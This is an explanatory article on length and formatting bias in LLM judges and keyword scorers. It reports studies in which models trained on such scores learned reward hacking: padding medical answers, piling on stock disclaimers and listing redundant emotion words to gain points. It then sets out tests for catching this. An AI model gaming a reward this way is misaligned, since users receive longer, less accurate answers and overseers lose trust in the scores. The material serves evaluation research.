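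The team tested three commercial research agents, which search the web and write long reports:

| Agent | Average length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 67.7% |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6,270 | 66.4% |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 56.6% |

For the Gemini and ChatGPT reports, the correlation between length and score was roughly 0.20 to 0.28, so length accounts for about 4–8% of the variation in each agent's scores. The correlation was lowest for Perplexity, which wrote about a quarter as much as Gemini and scored 11 points lower.

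Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the link to real information, since a longer report covers more criteria. They also concede that the judges could have been more lenient with long reports even on single criteria, and that only an experiment with the information held constant could separate the two explanations. (The tasks differ too, and some need a longer report than others, which can strengthen or hide a correlation.)

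Wordiness in the rubric itself lowered the judge's agreement with human graders more visibly. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Short examples that people added to the criteria raised agreement slightly. A developer who asks a model to improve a rubric should check the new version against human grades before using it.

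*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger link with length. Eight language models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians. The same models then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers to each question.

An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more. The table doesn't give the scale, but it is presumably the 0–5 average used in the paper's other score comparisons. If so, 0.59 points is almost half the gap between the best and worst of the eight models. The link was stronger in simulated consultations with patients, where a conversation twice as long ranked up to 3.00 places higher and scored up to 1.23 points more.

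Ansari and colleagues compared scores that the same judge gave to different answers to the same question, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. The result therefore can't be explained by hard questions needing longer answers or by better models writing more. It could still reflect content, since completeness was one of the criteria. Physicians could determine how much of the gain is deserved, but their review was incomplete when the paper appeared.

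The rubric may not have constrained the judges much. When they ranked a sample of the same answers without criteria, their rankings matched the original ones on 91.5% of answer pairs. General criteria like "completeness" leave a judge to decide how much is enough, whereas many RESEARCHRUBRICS criteria name a specific item that a report either contains or lacks. This difference might explain why length mattered less there, but the two studies measured the effect of length differently, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of rubric on the same answers.

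Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which some medical judges still gave long answers high scores after the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions. By contrast, the essay judge that Walsh and Ivan tested lowered its scores sharply for off-topic answers. Resistance to irrelevant text therefore depends on the particular judging system, and developers can't assume that every language-model judge has it.

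### How people respond to length and formatting

LLM judges are usually evaluated against human judgments, but people are not neutral about length either. In the French Compar:IA votes, when two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, being one standard deviation longer is associated with getting about 52% of the votes.

Llama's +0.44 on the expansion pairs corresponds to a 72 to 28 split if it declared no ties. That looks far more extreme than the French votes, but the comparison is rough because the French answers differed in content, which gave voters other reasons to choose. The expansion pairs offered almost no such reasons. A direct comparison would require people to judge the expansion pairs too.

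Soumik did make such a comparison for formatting, using a further 50 pairs that presented the same content once as plain prose and once with markdown. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, this preference was larger than the effect of length with the short prompt.

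Two people then judged 30 of those pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the LLM judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Soumik concludes that the LLM judges' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The gap is convincing for the judges near 97%, but less so for one at 73%, because 60 human verdicts leave a margin of error of about 13 points. Soumik was one of the two people, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance, which suggests that people don't share a clear preference.

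The judges' preference for markdown varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 for markdown on maths and factual questions, +0.50 on instruction-following tasks and 0.00 on creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may improve technical answers. The CDDBS scorer, by contrast, adds the same bonus for bold type whatever the subject.

A judge that ignored length and formatting might agree less with people, at least where people have a preference about either. The best judge for predicting human choices may not be the best for measuring the quality of the content, so developers need to decide which they want to do.

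### Keyword scorer and judge on the same answers

For a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clear answers so that the reasoning became absurd but the result stayed the same. The new answer to the pen question mentions "quantum shopping" and a dragon's scale before concluding that the pen costs $1. The table shows the scores the invented kettle scorer would give each version, alongside how the five 2026 judges behaved over all 500 questions.

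| Version | Kettle scorer, out of 25 | 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 6 | Chose it over the clumsy answer about 94–98% of the time |
| Clear answer, padded | 5 | Chose it 10–19 points less often |
| Clear answer with absurd reasoning | 6 | Changed their verdict in 89–97% of cases |
| Clumsy answer | 5 | Rarely chose it over the clear one |

The keyword scorer gives the nonsense the same score as the clear answer, and one point more than the clumsy but correct answer, because the nonsense contains a "therefore", which counts as depth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge in the study, changed its verdict in only 62% of cases when the reasoning became absurd, but the keyword scorer can't detect broken reasoning in any case.

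Padding lowered the keyword score by one point in this example because the rewrite replaced "therefore" with "thus", which isn't on the keyword list. In the kettle example, the added words raised the score by nine points.

Anyone can use the scoring rules to calculate how exact repetition will change a keyword score. Models that read the text are harder to predict, since Walsh and Ivan's system and the one Ravindran and Choi tested responded to duplicated answers in opposite ways.

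A developer can often work out the direction of a keyword scorer's length bias from its keyword lists and point values. An LLM judge's bias comes from its training and its prompt and can't be determined by inspection. Its direction has differed between models and between prompts for the same model.

This also affects how long a test result stays valid. A keyword program keeps its rules until someone edits them, so last year's padding test still describes how it treats the same texts. A judge may change without its user doing anything. Soumik used a general name for GPT-4o, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, and warns that this limits reproducibility. Even an unchanged judge can vary. The 2026 models repeated their own verdicts on everyday questions only 91–98% of the time. But a fixed keyword program doesn't guarantee comparable scores over time either. If a new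 model writes "thus" where the old one wrote "therefore", its scores will fall even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

If a keyword scorer gives no credit for "thus", a reader can see why by checking the keyword list and can fix the problem by editing it. An LLM judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not reveal what influenced the verdict. In one test by Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and chose the better answer. Across the whole test, such claims still changed 6% of its verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the researchers simply repeated the question.

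## What happens when a count becomes the target

A scorer's bias does more harm once someone acts on the scores. If a developer rejects every answer below a pass mark, or trains a model to earn more points, a bias of a few points on a single answer can shape most of the answers that users see.

### Selecting drafts by score

The simplest case is a gate, a check that makes the model write new drafts until one passes. Suppose the gate uses the ten-word list from earlier, with two hits per 100 words, and the model writes half of its drafts at 150 words and half at 600. If the gate requires five hits, a short draft passes 18% of the time and a long one 99%. Of the drafts that pass, 84% will be long, and the average length rises from 375 words to 529 even though the model hasn't changed. If the gate requires eight hits, 99% will be long.

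A developer can also generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. If scores and lengths roughly follow bell curves, the winner is longer than the average draft by

$$r \times e_n$$

standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between score and length and *e<sub>n</sub>* is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16). DistressBench found a correlation of 0.26 between repeated attempts by the same model. At that value, the best of 16 drafts is 0.46 standard deviations longer than average.

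The same formula works for quality, with *r* as the correlation between score and quality. Selection can therefore make answers both better and longer, and a developer who checks only for improvement may miss the added length. The effect is limited because selection can only choose among answers the model already writes. Even with 1,000 drafts, *e<sub>n</sub>* is only 3.24.

### How training magnifies a small difference

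Training removes that limit. In *reinforcement learning*, each update makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that earned a high score, or *reward*. Raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure is called *reward hacking*.

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares them with each other. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards answer *i*:

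$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for that answer and **r** contains the rewards for the whole group. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only relative differences. Suppose four answers are equally good, but three score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.52 because it contains a stray "however". Training reinforces the fourth answer exactly as strongly as it would if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1.

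Differences in quality usually outweigh such a small bonus. But when the answers in a group are about equally good, training favours those with the larger bonus, which shifts the model slightly towards producing similar answers. The shifted model then generates the next group, and the same comparison is repeated.

### Rewards for words

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The reward compared the model's list with labels from human annotators, treating synonyms as the same word.

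The trained model tended to produce long lists full of redundant emotion words. Adding a synonym carried no penalty and gave the model another chance to match a human label. The model had learned to exploit the coverage problem described earlier.

Lian and colleagues then reduced the reward for lists longer than the human one, which stopped the overlong lists. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 in the three versions with one. The extra words therefore added less than one point, but the model still learned to include them. The version with overlong lists scored highest of the four. The team noticed the problem by looking at the output, which was harder to read and took longer to generate.

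A reward closer to the "depth" scorers described earlier comes from Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*. They wanted a model to reason at greater length about maths problems, and one of their rewards counted the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively":

$$R = \frac{\min(A, 20)}{20} + C$$

*A* is the number of hits, and *C* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each hit adds 0.05 until the count reaches 20. A wrong answer with 20 hits gets 0 and a correct answer with none gets 1, so keyword hits can never raise a wrong answer's score above a correct one's.

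Responses grew longer, and of the five methods Chen and colleagues tried for encouraging longer responses, this was the only one that didn't noticeably affect accuracy. They plot the results as curves, without exact figures. Another method replaced the word count with the response's length as a share of the maximum allowed. That reward also ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, but accuracy fell because more responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

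Giving correctness the larger weight did not prevent damage. If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, only the bonus separates them. The word bonus stopped at 20 hits, while the length bonus kept rising up to the limit. That may explain the different results, although Chen and colleagues emphasise that the word bonus encouraged reasoning steps rather than length itself. They didn't test the word bonus without its cap.

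The same project also shows why someone might want to count these words. In another run, Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school maths competition, rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. Responses also became longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became more common. Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a consequence of better performance, not its cause. A word count could have been a fair sign of progress in that run, but rewarding the words would not necessarily have produced the same progress.

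Maths is also easier to evaluate than advice because a program can check the final answer. If a model learned to write "however" 20 times in a reply about a career change, there would be no answer key for checking whether the reply had improved.

### Training on a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on rubric scores as rewards. The scorer was an LLM judge rather than a keyword program, and it used a separate natural-language rubric for each medical or science question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met.

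The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers. Training never used the panel's grades, so the model could not learn what the panel would accept.

#### Points that the answer had not earned

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models trained with the weak judge on medical questions showed much the same rise as the small one.

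Length followed a similar pattern. On medical questions, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. On science questions, they became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long.

With the weak judge, the reward was still at or near its peak at the end of training, though the panel's scores had stopped rising much earlier, so tracking the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

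In about a third of the false credits, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

#### Points that the answer had earned

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using the strong judge, then had the panel of three judges compare the final model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

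The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including content. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average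 answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The 90.2% includes some criteria that a response could easily fail by adding text, such as using clear, jargon-free language. These criteria belong to a style category with 11.3% of the weight. Without that whole category, presence-based criteria would still carry about 79%.

The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The answers met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%, yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly lower for safety. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer. The gain was much smaller on criteria that required a specific factual statement, from 21.1% to 33.7%, probably because the model has to know the fact.

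Longer answers also contained more false statements. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect claims (0.204), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.008). This suggests that errors increased mainly because the model made more claims, each with some chance of being wrong.

#### How far to trust the result

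Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence-based criteria and length correlational. For the same prompt, the correlation with length was 0.525 for presence-based criteria and −0.005 for criteria about avoiding things. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation compares versions of the model from different points in training, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. Length and presence-based scores both rose, while the other scores stayed nearly flat. The correlations therefore mostly reflect those trends, and they would look similar if something other than the presence-based criteria had made the answers longer.

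The judges without the rubric also had guidance. Their instructions were to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. Some of the 78.4% may come from that wording. Recent judges also penalise padding, perhaps more than people would. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel applied individual criteria, but no people compared the whole answers. The lower ratings for factual correctness are harder to explain by stylistic preference.

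The comparison on HealthBench prompts gave a milder result. Conciseness fell by 1.38 points, overall quality fell by 0.24, and answers became 1.7 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the model had trained on the original rubrics, so HealthBench's balance can't explain why the answers lengthened less. Testing whether balance helps would require training a model on the more balanced rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results.

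### What carries over to keyword scorers

Word lists for breadth, depth and actionability consist almost entirely of presence-based criteria, so the imbalance is probably at least as strong as in the medical rubrics. The false credits should also be worse, because even a strong judge sometimes accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires, and a program that searches for "see a doctor" cannot detect whether a reason follows.

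The growth in length is less certain to carry over. To satisfy a judge that reads the text, the model had to write statements that at least resembled the required content, which takes many more words than inserting keywords. Adding eleven stray words raised the short kettle answer from 6 to 19 points out of 25, and the scorer's caps limit how much a much longer answer could gain. A model trained on such a scorer might learn to write fairly short answers crammed with listed words, while an uncapped count would reward it for writing as much as possible.

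Training often penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With that penalty, the model would be more likely to work "furthermore" and "as a next step" into normal sentences than to print them as a bare list. That could be worse for the developer, who would notice a bare list at a glance but might miss fluent filler.

### Rewards that did not produce padding

A crude count does not always lead to padding. Ahmadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 small reward programs, then used each to train Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school maths problems. The most successful program counted the non-empty lines in the model's reasoning. It gave 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for no reasoning section. It did not check whether the lines made sense, but three other rewards for the format and the correct answer were also always active.

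Accuracy was 64.9% with the line-count reward and 43.8% with only the other three rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues checked the model's answers to 1,319 test problems for padding. The answers averaged 6.13 lines, more than the three needed for full points. Correct answers were longer than wrong ones (6.47 lines against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This pattern would be unlikely if the model were adding empty filler.

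The audit rules out the crudest form of padding, but it doesn't show whether the reward changed the number of lines, because it compares right answers with wrong ones rather than the trained model with the original. If the original model already wrote about six lines, most of its answers would have earned the full 3 points before training, leaving little reason to add more lines. Ahmadi and colleagues say that subtler kinds of hacking remain possible.

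Rewarding brevity also led to very low accuracy in two of the other programs. One gave its largest bonus only to correct answers with no more than 30 words of reasoning. The trained model wrote almost no reasoning and got 1,270 of the 1,319 problems wrong. The other favoured reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, and accuracy fell to 9.4% because harder problems needed more space.

In medicine, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, trained models on a rubric without making their answers longer. They condensed HealthBench's detailed criteria into 29 general ones. For each conversation, one language model selected the relevant criteria (11.5 on average), and another judged whether the answer met them. The average length of the final answer depended on the reward:

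| Training reward | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Doctors' criteria for each conversation | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) Quality, as measured by the doctors' original criteria, improved as the answers became shorter.

One of the 29 criteria is that an answer should not be long or redundant, and another is that it should not include invented clinical information. These criteria probably helped shorten the answers, but they can't fully explain the change, because answers also became shorter with the other two rewards. The task may also have mattered. Yang and colleagues trained on health data tasks, which include turning a parent's notes about a child's earache into a structured medical record. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported. The trained model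 left them out, which made the record shorter and more accurate.

The selected criteria were also in the prompt during training, so the model could read them instead of discovering them by trial and error. Yang and colleagues caution that shorter answers can still exploit a rubric, for example with stock phrases or too many disclaimers. They didn't ask judges to compare answers without a rubric, the test that exposed the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' model.

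### What separates the cases

These studies differ in where the reward stops rising and in whether extra text can lower it:

| Reward | When extra text stops earning points | What extra text can cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels (Lian and colleagues) | When the list matches all the human labels | Nothing for synonyms | Long, redundant lists |
| Response length (Chen and colleagues) | At the maximum length | The answer, if the response gets cut off | Longer responses, lower accuracy |
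| "Wait", "however" and similar words (Chen and colleagues) | At 20 hits | The answer, if the response gets cut off | Longer responses, no marked effect on accuracy |
| Lines of reasoning (Ahmadi and colleagues) | At three lines | Nothing directly | No sign of simple padding |
| Medical rubric (Mahmoud and colleagues) | When the answer meets every presence-based criterion | Points from 8.6% of the weight | Answers 2.8 times as long, lower overall ratings |
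| Health-SCORE (Yang and colleagues) | When the answer meets every selected presence-based criterion | Points for verbosity and invention | Answers about half as long, higher quality scores |

A low cap seems to help if ordinary answers already reach it. The maths model usually wrote more than three lines, so padding would not have raised its score. The medical model initially met only about a quarter of the presence-based criteria, so nearly every answer could still gain points. A cap far above what a normal answer contains would leave the same incentive.

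Penalties for unwanted text probably help too, but a few aren't always enough. The medical rubrics had some, and the answers still nearly tripled in length. In Health-SCORE, all selected criteria count equally, and the one against verbosity makes up about 9% of an average rubric. That is roughly the same share as all the criteria about avoiding things in the medical rubrics combined.

The amount of training could also matter. Ahmadi and colleagues ran 500 steps with four answers per question and updated only a small set of added parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues ran about as many steps, but with 16 answers per question and larger batches. The maths model might start padding its answers after more training.

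Among these studies, only the one by Lian and colleagues changed one of these features by itself, by adding the penalty that stopped the overlong lists. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run a similar test on their rubrics, but they suggest reweighting different kinds of criteria or adding specific penalties as next steps. The same experiment on a keyword scorer for advice would be easy to score. Until someone runs it, a scorer for open-ended advice looks riskier as a reward than the line count did, because there is no correct answer to check and an ordinary answer seldom uses every word on the scorer's lists.

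## How to check whether a rubric measures quality or surface features

Training a model on a scorer is an expensive way to find out that the scorer rewards padding. Five cheaper tests can reveal the weakness beforehand:

| Test | What it changes | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only baseline | A word count replaces the scorer | The scorer agrees with people more often than the word count does | There is no evidence that the word lists add anything to length |
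| Correlation without length | The calculation removes whatever length predicts | A clear link between score and quality remains | The scorer may be following length, or good answers may need more space |
| Perturbation tests | One property of each answer | The score changes only if the quality does | A particular rule responds to the wrong thing |
| Comparison of dimensions | One quality at a time | Each dimension responds to its own quality | Several dimensions measure the same thing under different names |
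| Shorter-is-better pairs | The usual link between length and quality | The shorter answer wins | The scorer chooses by length |

### What to prepare

The developer needs several answers to each question, from the kinds of models and tasks the scorer will be used on. The baseline and the correlation also require people to rank or grade the answers. A developer without human judgements can start with the perturbation tests.

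It helps to first grade an answer that should get zero and one that should get full marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, did this with LLM judges on 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges graded a blank answer sheet and the official answers, where the exam board had published them. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

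The invented kettle scorer fails this check because it gives a blank answer 5 points out of 25 and the correct 41-word answer 6. The blank answer keeps full marks for commitment because it contains no evasive phrases.

Consistent scores are not evidence of accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judge models score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the responses the same score every time, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. A keyword program always gives the same response the same score, so running it twice doesn't test its quality.

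### The length-only baseline

One check uses pairs of answers to the same question where people have chosen the better one. It compares how often the scorer gives the chosen answer more points, with half credit for ties, and how often the chosen answer is the longer one. The first rate should be clearly higher than the second.

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) provides a length baseline for machine-written notes of medical consultations. The time people needed to correct a note had a rank correlation of 0.413 with the number of sentences in it. A metric with a lower correlation with correction time would be less useful than counting the sentences.

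*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) examined established metrics that score a text without comparing it with a reference answer. According to the summary in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), these metrics often correlated more strongly with surface properties such as length than with human scores.

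Only the pairs on which the scorer and the word count disagree can show which better predicts the preferred answer. In an invented set of 300 pairs, the scorer picks the preferred answer in 210 (70%), and the longer answer is preferred in 192 (64%). The two methods disagree on 60 pairs, with the scorer right on 39 and the word count right on 21. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the scorer is probably better. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 13 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

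The test should also match the scorer's intended use. A program that chooses between two drafts must be right about single answers, while a leaderboard needs only the right order of models. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found statistically significant correlations between every metric and the human ratings for single sentences, but only one for whole systems. (There were far fewer systems than sentences, which makes significance harder to reach.)

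As with pfgen-bench, models that differ widely in quality can make a metric look better than it is. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the example of ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Its correlation with human judgements was close to zero when the systems had nearly equal scores. A developer who wants to compare similar models should therefore test the scorer on similar models.

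### The correlation without length

A *partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third one predicts. Here, the developer predicts the score from length, predicts quality from length, and then correlates the errors of the two predictions. With *S* for score, *Q* for quality and *L* for length, the formula is

$$r_{SQ \cdot L} = \frac{r_{SQ} - r_{SL}\, r_{QL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SL}^2)(1 - r_{QL}^2)}}$$

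In an invented example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.50, score and length 0.80, and quality and length 0.55. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.80 \times 0.55}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.64)(1 - 0.3025)}} = \frac{0.06}{0.501} \approx 0.12$$

Little of the scorer's 0.50 correlation with human ratings remains after controlling for length. If its correlation with length were only 0.30, 0.42 would remain. Two scorers can therefore have the same correlation with human ratings but differ greatly in how much of it length could explain.

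The formula assumes linear relationships. Coverage rises quickly with length in short answers and flattens out in long ones, so the logarithm of length or a rank correlation may fit better. A high partial correlation doesn't rule out structure bias, because scores could still depend on the number of bullets. The developer can test this by also controlling for formatting.

This calculation also discounts useful content that takes extra words. Suppose two answers are identical except that one includes a necessary safety warning. That answer is better and longer, and the calculation attributes part of the improvement to length. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), models fine-tuned on curated examples wrote more than twice as many words as the baseline model (about 340 against 152), and they tended to win on the prompts where they wrote more. The training was meant to produce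 fuller answers, so the extra length may partly reflect its intended effect.

A low partial correlation is therefore a reason to edit some answers and see what happens, not proof that the scorer is bad.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code, checks for length bias more directly. It subtracts the human score from the LLM judges' score for each answer and correlates the difference with answer length. The correlation was 0.179, so the judges' scores tended to rise slightly relative to human scores as answers got longer, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in the difference. But the average difference did not rise steadily with length. The judges scored answers under 100 words 4.9 points lower than people did, answers of 100 to 300 words 1.2 points lower, and longer answers 3.1 points lower.

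For a keyword scorer, the developer would first have to put its scores and the human grades on the same scale. This method also misses any length bias that the scorer and the human graders share, because subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

### When longer answers score higher but wordier writers don't

A positive correlation between length and score doesn't establish length bias, even among answers to the same question. In Lin's study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the 24 questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers using the exams' scoring guides. For each judge, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74.

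The average scores don't show the strong preference for long answers that this result seems to suggest. Sonnet's answers were roughly 520 characters long and Luna's 230, but their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. Luna at high effort scored highest, at 0.934, with answers averaging 234 characters.

An invented question shows how both findings can be true:

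| Writer | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brief A | 200 | 0.80 |
| Brief B | 230 | 0.88 |
| Brief C | 260 | 0.94 |
| Wordy A | 480 | 0.81 |
| Wordy B | 520 | 0.89 |
| Wordy C | 560 | 0.95 |

1. Among the brief writers, the longest answer scores highest because it covers the most required points. The same is true among the wordy writers.
2. Each wordy writer scores 0.01 higher than the brief writer with the same letter.
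3. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so these tiny leads count as much as large ones. Across the six answers it is 0.71.
4. The average scores differ by just 0.01, although the wordy answers are 2.3 times as long.
5. Suppose nine questions look like this, and on a tenth the wordy writers average 0.09 less than the brief ones. The median correlation is still 0.71, but both groups now have the same average over the ten questions.

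Lin calls the result an *aggregation reversal*, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined or compared. Among answers to the same question, length is a sign of completeness, because more complete answers tend to be longer and better. But when a wordy style is compared with a brief one, the extra length may only reflect phrasing.

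Equal averages don't rule out length bias, though. If Sonnet's answers were weaker in substance, the judges could still have produced equal averages by rewarding length. Only human markers could settle this, and Lin had none. The study also compares just two models, so it offers only one comparison of writing styles.

The result doesn't contradict the higher scores that Ansari and colleagues found for longer medical answers. They controlled for the model that wrote each answer to remove the average difference between brief and wordy models, the difference Lin examined.

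A developer should calculate how length relates to score both within each question and across writers. If longer answers score higher within questions but wordier writers don't score higher overall, a plausible explanation is that the longer answers are more complete. If wordier writers also score higher, the developer needs to find out whether their answers are better.

### Perturbation tests

The table gives seven edits and what the invented kettle scorer does with each:

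| Edit | Expected result | What a failure means | Kettle scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad with sentences that add nothing | No change or a loss | The scorer rewards length or common words | 6 to 15 |
| Duplicate the whole answer | No change or a loss | Repeated hits earn points | 20 to 21 |
| Shuffle the sentences | A loss if the order matters | The scorer ignores order | 20 to 20 |
| Strip headings, bold type and lists | No change, unless the user needs the layout | Formatting earns points by itself | 20 to 15 |
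| Replace the rewarded words with synonyms | No change | The scorer measures wording | 20 to 9 |
| Add a string of listed words | A loss | Words earn points without making sense | 6 to 19 |
| Swap a true claim for a false one | A clear loss | The scorer does not detect errors | 6 to 6 |

The kettle scorer fails all seven. For the last edit, replacing "white vinegar" with "cooking oil" makes the instructions useless without changing the score.

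The developer can predict some of these results by reading the code. For example, a program that only counts words across a whole answer gives the same score if the sentences are reordered. Testing padding and synonyms on real answers is more important, because their effects depend on which words people and models use.

Someone should also check that each edit meant to preserve quality does so. *Penalizing Length* used pairs of translations that differed in length, and two professional annotators judged each pair independently. It kept a pair only if both annotators considered the translations equally good. This check removed 92 of the 1,851 pairs, about 5%, all of which had already passed automatic checks.

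It is best to apply an edit at several strengths. Walsh and Ivan increased the share of corrupted characters in steps of five percentage points, which showed where scores began to fall steeply. Scores from keyword scorers with thresholds can also change abruptly. Adding padding 25 words at a time would show where these changes occur, whereas a single test with 50 extra words might miss them.

The developer should record the average change in score, but also how many answers cross the pass mark and how many pairs of answers change order, since those changes affect which answers users see.

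How serious a failure is depends on what the scorer is used for. A scorer that is easy to fool with a string of keywords may still be good enough for sorting ordinary drafts, where nobody writes such strings, but it would be unsafe as a training reward.

### Whether the dimensions differ

A scorer may report breadth, depth and actionability as separate numbers even though all three mainly reflect the length of the output. The developer can check this by correlating each score with the others and with length.

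Suppose depth and breadth have a correlation of 0.72, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with length. Their partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.85 \times 0.85}{1 - 0.85^2} \approx -0.01$$

Length can account for the whole relationship between the two dimensions. In this invented case, both may measure little more than word count.

Some correlation between dimensions is normal, because a good answer is often good in several ways. Human ratings are a useful comparison, but they can also be too similar across dimensions. *JudgmentBench* cites research on the *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression of the work influences the marks for each criterion.

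A low correlation can also mislead if almost every answer gets the same score on a dimension. The kettle scorer would give most answers 4 or 5 out of 5 for commitment, which leaves little variation for length to explain. Lin found this problem in a measure of agreement between judges. On exam questions without a published scoring guide, the measure fell to 0.466, compared with at least 0.94 on the others. The judges differed no more than usual in how they scored each answer, but they gave all the answers nearly the same mark. The developer should therefore check the spread of the scores before interpreting a correlation.

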